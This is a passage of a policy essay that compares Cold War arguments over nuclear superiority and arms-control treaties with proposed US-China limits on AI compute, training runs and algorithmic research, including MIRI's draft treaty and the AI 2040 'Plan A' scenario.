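Besides the ratio and the difference, Nitze considered the absolute level of the forces left to the weaker side. He conceded that deterrence could survive unfavourable ratios if the weaker side had enough forces left to threaten most of the enemy's military and industrial targets. His opponents thought only this absolute level mattered.

Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary from 1961 to 1968, had made the ability to retaliate official policy under the name of assured destruction. The Congressional Record quotes his 1966 requirement that American forces be able to inflict unacceptable damage "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". In 1965 he had suggested that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and two-thirds of its industry would be enough. Suppose that reaching this threshold takes 500 warheads. In the example, the victim has enough left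 with one warhead per missile but too few with three. With ten, it has 1,000 left, twice what it needs, although its rival then has eight times as many. Missiles on submarines at sea, which the example leaves out, would survive in every case.

Kissinger made the same point in 1973 when he asked what difference it made if ICBMs were vulnerable, as long as bombers and submarines could survive. At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, he asked in exasperation what strategic superiority was and what anyone could do with it when there were so many weapons. He later regretted the remark. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he recalled that American strategy since 1945 had relied on superior nuclear forces to make up for the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. An ally that depended on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might therefore care about superiority even if the United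 States was safe from attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the argument most fully in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that a state with more warheads still could not protect its cities, so the outcome of a crisis would depend on which side was more willing to run risks.

Nitze answered that a president with enough warheads would still have to decide how to use them. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of him, describes the case he feared, in which a Soviet strike destroys the American ICBMs but spares most cities. The president can then attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities will be next, or surrender. Nitze thought surrender very unlikely, but he believed the mere possibility would encourage the Soviet Union to take risks elsewhere.

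He also doubted that the United States would stay above the threshold. At a meeting with Jimmy Carter in July 1976, he cited a study which found that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population, far less than McNamara's quarter to a third. The study assumed that the Soviet Union would evacuate and shelter its people. Carter's other advisers called the estimate a worst case that relied on questionable assumptions about civil defence and American targeting. Still, how many warheads were enough depended partly on what the other side did to protect itself.

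### Do superior arsenals win crises?

Later researchers tried to settle the matter with data. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. His explanation, which draws on Jervis's side of the debate, is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run more risk.

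In the same journal that year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from others. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable.

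Both studies could be right, because they make different comparisons. Kroenig compares larger and smaller arsenals in crises between nuclear powers, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. Kroenig's 52 pairings also count each confrontation twice, once from each side, which leaves few independent cases. States with superior nuclear forces often had other advantages too, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nitze, who took part in it, thought the Soviet leaders concluded that American nuclear superiority had decided the outcome, while the Americans gave more weight to their control of the seas around Cuba. This evidence is too thin to show that a larger ratio wins crises, and it doesn't separate the effect of a ratio from that of an absolute gap.

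### From launchers to warheads

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to the equal levels Jackson had called for. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The second limit was the first to restrict multiple warheads, but it counted only the missiles that carried them, so a missile with three warheads counted the same as one with ten.

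Equal numbers of launchers therefore did not equalise throw-weight. Nitze expected the Soviet Union to end up with about 15 million pounds of throw-weight, including an allowance for bombers, and at least three times as much missile throw-weight as the United States. He proposed allowing no more than 50 SS-18s and 500 of the next-largest types, which would have cut that ratio to one and a half to one. He also warned that cutting launchers without cutting throw-weight would make matters worse. If the Soviet Union could aim the same 3,000 warheads at 500 American silos instead of 1,000, each silo would face six warheads instead of three.

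The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* shows that the next treaty kept both Vladivostok ceilings. It also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, with a maximum of ten for the SS-18. The United States never ratified the treaty because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would observe it, and the American commitment lasted until 1986.

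The first treaty to limit warheads directly was START I, signed in 1991, almost two decades after the freeze on launchers. One reason for the delay was that satellites could count silos and missile submarines but could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, which START I let inspectors check. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads, counted using an agreed number for each type of missile, and also capped missile throw-weight. New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550 and counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile.

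### Missiles and chips

Like the Interim Agreement, a freeze on chips would limit the number of objects that inspectors can find, but not the technology that multiplies what each object can do. The agreement also let each side modernise its missiles, which is similar to letting each side replace old chips one for one.

But efficiency gains can spread faster than MIRVs did, and they are harder to observe. The United States spent several years building new missiles and refitting submarines to deploy MIRVs, and the Soviet Union could watch it happen. A developer can run a better algorithm on every chip it owns within days of discovering it, without changing anything outside the data centre. Inspectors can count a missile's warheads by removing the nose cone, but they have no comparable way to measure the efficiency of a training run, because it depends on code that a developer would be very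 reluctant to show to a rival.

The argument from sufficiency is the hardest to apply to AI compute. Planners could estimate how many warheads it would take to destroy a given share of a country's population and industry, and submarines could keep that many out of an attacker's reach. No known amount of AI compute would guarantee the ability to retaliate. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage, and what a given number of chips could do to a rival depends on how good the rival's own systems are at defence. A country with nuclear weapons can still deter an invasion or a nuclear attack, however few chips it has. But those weapons would do little to stop it losing markets, secrets or influence to a rival with better AI, and it has no equivalent of McNamara's threshold for judging how much compute is enough for those contests.

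## Two draft agreements and the rules that would hold a gap steady

The 1972 missile freeze limited launchers but not warheads. Two recent AI proposals try to control the efficiency multiplier as well. A draft treaty from MIRI would stop large training runs and ban much of the research on algorithms, but owners could keep buying chips and running existing models. A scenario called Plan A would let the world's compute grow about ten-thousandfold in a decade, under inspection, while holding back algorithmic progress. Most of the tables so far are based on a plain chip freeze. Neither proposal calls for one, though some critics of Plan A would prefer something close to it.

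### MIRI's cap on training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article. They define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and enforce these limits on training:

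| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved techniques |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The cap is about a hundredth of the compute in today's largest runs. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level where they expect danger, to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

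Owners would also have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned run on undeclared chips would be slow.

The cap removes the training gap for new models. If 16 H100s need two years for the largest legal run, 384 could finish it in a month. China could do about 5,000 such runs at once with its 2 million chips, and America about 36,000 with its 14 million. America could do seven times as many runs, but its largest legal run would be no bigger than China's.

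The draft lets everyone keep running old models, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models from before mid-2025 that exceeded the cap. Whichever side had the better models when the agreement began would keep them, and its rival could not legally train equivalents. Chinese developers, who lag by several months, could no longer catch up by waiting for cheaper training, so their lag would become a lasting difference in capability. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but on these terms America would keep its existing lead and give up only the chance to extend it.

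The draft does much less to limit the number of copies each side can run. Chip makers could keep producing as long as inspectors tracked every chip to a declared facility. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit annual production to prevent stockpiling, but only if both agreed. Suppose they did not agree, and the two chip stocks kept growing at the rates assumed earlier, 2.6-fold a year in America and 1.9-fold in China. For that case, the table compares the hardware available for running models after three years with the outcome of a plain chip freeze in which efficiency triples annually.

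| After three years | American compute (millions) | Chinese compute (millions) | Compute ratio | Absolute gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, no algorithmic progress | 246 | 14 | 18 | 232 |
| Chip freeze, efficiency triples yearly | 378 | 54 | 7 | 324 |

A Chinese negotiator should prefer the chip freeze if they care about the ratio, and MIRI's draft if they care about the absolute gap. The assumed growth rates are probably too high for MIRI's draft, because companies that could not train bigger models would have less reason to buy chips and because the draft bans research on more efficient chips.

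The copies would all be of old or small models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. That is less certain now that Anthropic credits its models with leading a quarter of its research and development work. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

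The ban on research is meant to keep the cap effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same assurance. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut training compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research.

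### Plan A and the ten-thousandfold build-up

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a story about the next fourteen years, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast episode on the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. They say about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

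Companies could still look for better algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Most progress would come from bigger training runs instead. Forethought's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* takes the growth rates from the plan's supplement. The world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. That is roughly a hundredfold increase in each period.

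The plan also changes who owns the compute. Before the deal, America has 80 per cent of it, China 8 and everyone else 12. In 2040 America has 35 per cent, China 20 and everyone else 45. The table sets the world's compute in 2030 at 100 units.

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| United States | 80 | 350,000 |
| China | 8 | 200,000 |
| Compute ratio | 10 | 1.75 |
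| Absolute gap | 72 | 150,000 |

China's proportional shortfall shrinks from tenfold to 1.75-fold, while the absolute gap grows about 2,000-fold. The time lag falls only slightly because compute growth slows. When compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold shortfall takes 1.4 years to make up. At the later period's average growth of about 60 per cent a year, a 1.75-fold shortfall still takes 1.2 years.

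These figures apply to both training and running models, because the same chips do both. For training, the lag matters less than it would in a race, because both sides would have the same published algorithms and the consortium would decide when anyone could go further. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, with AI that outperforms top human experts.

The plan relies on compute because chips are harder to steal than ideas. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world had about 200 million at the start of 2029, a ratio of 400 to 1. The covert project gains nothing when the legal projects add chips, but if they develop better algorithms, it gets the same multiplier as everyone else once those leak, unless the algorithms work best in large runs. A change as dependent on scale as the move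 from LSTMs to Transformers would widen a 400 to 1 gap to about 4,100 to 1, but a 1.75 to 1 gap to only 2.2 to 1.

### Objections to letting compute grow

Forethought compares the new data centres to dry tinder because it worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make the explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would run 25 times as fast as without the build-up if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. This danger depends on the total stock, whatever the ratio or gap between the two countries.

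Banned algorithms would add to it, because everyone would know them but nobody would be using them, and a government that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. If they raised efficiency tenfold and China adopted them first, China, with 20 per cent of the world's compute, would go from four-sevenths of America's effective compute to almost six times America's, until America adopted them too.

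Plan A would put each side's data centres within reach of the other. America's would be in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. If either government cheated, the other could shut down its chips and destroy its data centres.

Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Finding a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. The victim would also lose its own data centres and most of the physical economy, since chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too. Carrying out the threat would be even worse for China. Both countries would keep some chips in cold storage, in the proportions they had before the deal, and these would survive. If China punished an American violation, the US advantage would therefore go from less than 2 to 1 back to 10 to 1.

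If nobody carried out the threat, China would enter the race with a far larger share of the world's compute than it has today and with every published algorithm. Forethought thinks this could end in Chinese dominance, although it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such dominance. It would like a version of the plan that better preserves the present balance.

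It leans towards the alternative, which is to stop building chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through software. This is the plain chip freeze, with some control over the speed of A. Forethought's main argument is that governments could reverse this choice later by adding chips if software proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once they had them. One drawback is that better software leaks to covert projects. Forethought also thinks that large models whose reasoning people can read are safer than smaller models that reason in a form people can't follow.

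AI Futures Project invited comments on the scenario. One participant proposed a similar "Plan A*" and thought limits on compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. A Plan A author has since suggested writing out such a variant, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

Another commenter, objecting from the opposite side, expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading such findings. A Plan A co-author replied that he was open to penalties if governments had the will, but that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The two mostly disagree about whether a large leap in efficiency is likely without a lot of compute. If such a leap is likely, publishing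 everything is the most dangerous part of Plan A.

### Five ways to adjust a frozen stock

Governments that froze chip stocks but let algorithms improve would have to decide what to keep steady. Suppose again that the larger holder has 10 units of compute and the smaller has 1, and that efficiency then triples.

| Rule | Chips afterwards | Effective compute | Compute ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
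| No adjustment | 10 and 1 | 30 and 3 | 10 | 27 |
| Both retire two-thirds | 3.33 and 0.33 | 10 and 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the larger holder cuts | 4 and 1 | 12 and 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Only the smaller holder adds | 10 and 7 | 30 and 21 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Both add 5 | 15 and 6 | 45 and 18 | 2.5 | 27 |

To keep the absolute gap at its starting level, the difference in chips has to shrink as fast as A grows:

new difference in chips = starting difference / A

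After one tripling, the difference between the stocks has to fall from 9 to 3. The parties can cut the larger stock to 4, raise the smaller one to 7, or combine smaller changes to both. If only the larger holder cuts, its stock goes from 10 to 4 to 2 to 1.33 over three triplings. The ratio also falls to 1.33, so a rule that holds the gap steady brings the two stocks close to parity.

Retiring the same share of both stocks is the only rule in the table that preserves the ratio and the gap together. It does so by stopping all growth in effective compute, and no rule can avoid that. If the ratio stays at R and the gap at G, the smaller holder's effective compute has to be

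E₂ = G / (R − 1)

which does not change. With a ratio of 10 and a gap of 9, it is always 1. A government that asks for a stable ratio and a stable gap is therefore asking for a complete halt, and the smaller holder would never reach any threshold it had not already passed.

Equal additions leave the difference in chips at 9, so the absolute gap after the tripling is 27, the same as without them. But the ratio falls to 2.5, and the time lag at threefold yearly progress falls from 25 months to 10. Nobody has to destroy any chips, but the total stock almost doubles, so Forethought's objection to Plan A applies again.

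Suppose an agreement instead caps each training run at 1 unit. Both holders can then train equally good models, and better ones after the tripling. Once training is over, the larger holder runs copies on 10 units and the smaller on 1, so the gap in copies still grows from 9 to 27.

If the parties also divide the cap by A each year, it falls to a third of a unit, then a ninth, and the best model anyone may train stops improving. The gap in copies still grows, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model. Only a limit on chips, or on what their owners do with them, would stop that growth.

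### Why each side might refuse

Suppose America has 14 million chips and China 2 million, as before. If only the larger holder had to cut, America would give up 8 million chips after the first tripling. Two triplings later it would have 2.4 million left, and China would have given up none. An American government seems unlikely to sign this unless it feared a race far more than it valued its lead.

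If both sides retired two-thirds of their chips, America would lose 9.3 million and China 1.3 million. Both could still do as much work as on the first day, since the remaining chips would be three times as productive. But American companies, which own most of the hardware, would bear most of the loss. China would also have to accept its starting disadvantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

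China would do best if only it could add chips. It would need 8 million more to restore the starting gap after efficiency triples once. Making them at Huawei's recent rate would take about 25 years, so China would have to buy them abroad. Its benefit from the deal would therefore depend on suppliers that America can influence. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would normally let members sell chips to each other. But sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese consent, because a country could use them to build up an industry and then leave the coalition.

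An unadjusted freeze suits America better. China might still accept one to stop the ratio from widening, or refuse because it fears a threshold that only America could ever reach.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government would behave as Plan A requires. Official Chinese policy supports international work on AI safety but insists on sovereignty, the right to development and home-grown technology. It would be hard to reconcile that policy with Chinese data centres in Canada that need Washington's permission to operate. Friedman also doubts that an American president could quickly compel the leading laboratories, reorganise the country's computing and commit the country to an international regime for ten years. Plan A itself puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, according to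 Rodriguez and Cox.

Another response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. Plan A details how governments would see each other's compute, but the response argues that this is only half of a deal. Two governments that can see every chip may still disagree about whether a new algorithm is too dangerous or whether the smaller party may add a million chips.

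MIRI's draft does have a procedure for changing the cap. The head of the coalition's technical body could change it at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either government could veto it. A dispute about A would leave the old cap in force while better algorithms made it more permissive. An agreement could reverse this default by lowering the cap every year unless both governments voted to keep it.

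### Putting a number on the multiplier

Every rule that divides by A needs an agreed value for it, but the published estimates are far apart. Suppose regulators divide the cap by 3 every year, and the parties believe this holds effective compute constant. If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, then after three years the cap allows 37 times as much effective compute as at the start. If efficiency in small runs grows only 1.9-fold a year, as Forethought's reading of the experiments implies, the same rule cuts effective compute to a quarter of its starting level over those three years.

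Governments would also have reasons to argue for different efficiency multipliers. If only America cuts its stock to keep the gap steady, an annual multiplier of 3 leaves it 6 million chips after the first year, while a multiplier of 10 leaves it 3.2 million. Credible published estimates support both multipliers. The naval negotiators at Washington could look at the unfinished ships they argued about, but governments couldn't inspect an efficiency multiplier that way.

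MIRI's draft would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone planning one would have to show inspectors the code and data and hand over the model on request. By testing these models, the technical body could see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep it "somewhat" up to date with progress that happens despite the ban. But developers would have no reason to reveal their best methods in a run that inspectors watch, and testing models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would miss gains that appear only in larger runs.

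Publication, as in Plan A, would make secrecy harder, but it would still leave two values of A to measure. The value for the algorithms in use determines what each side can do today, and the value for the algorithms the consortium had forbidden determines what each side could do the day after leaving the agreement.

Even with perfect measurement, the compute needed for a given capability would still fall too low for inspectors to monitor. The table shows how long this would take. The middle column gives the time until 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, achieves what 10²⁴ FLOP does now. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s running for a year could match a current frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

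| Annual multiplier | 10²² FLOP matches 10²⁴ | 16 H100s match 10²⁶ in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

Regulators could respond by lowering the size of cluster that owners may leave undeclared. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, but that it is unclear how easy this is for 1,000 chips and that it may become quite difficult below 100. They already regard 16 as a challenging limit. *The Closing Window* also suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic of a training run spread over many sites. It describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Those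 limits would lose much of their effect once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If owners declared 99 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 1 per cent would be 200,000 chips. On the draft's assumptions, those could complete about 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP every month. If the undeclared share stayed the same, the number of hidden chips would double each time the world's stock doubled, and each tripling of efficiency would triple what those chips could do.

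*The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, which anyone can copy, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a cap on training runs no longer protects anyone from it, and a holder of a few chips who has a copy has passed the threshold just as a holder of millions has.

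### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

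By 7 October neither government had announced a joint limit on chips, training runs or algorithms. MIRI's staged version of its treaty would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, and an incident channel could be one of them. But an incident channel doesn't let either side count the other's chips, which they would need to do before a freeze at any ratio.
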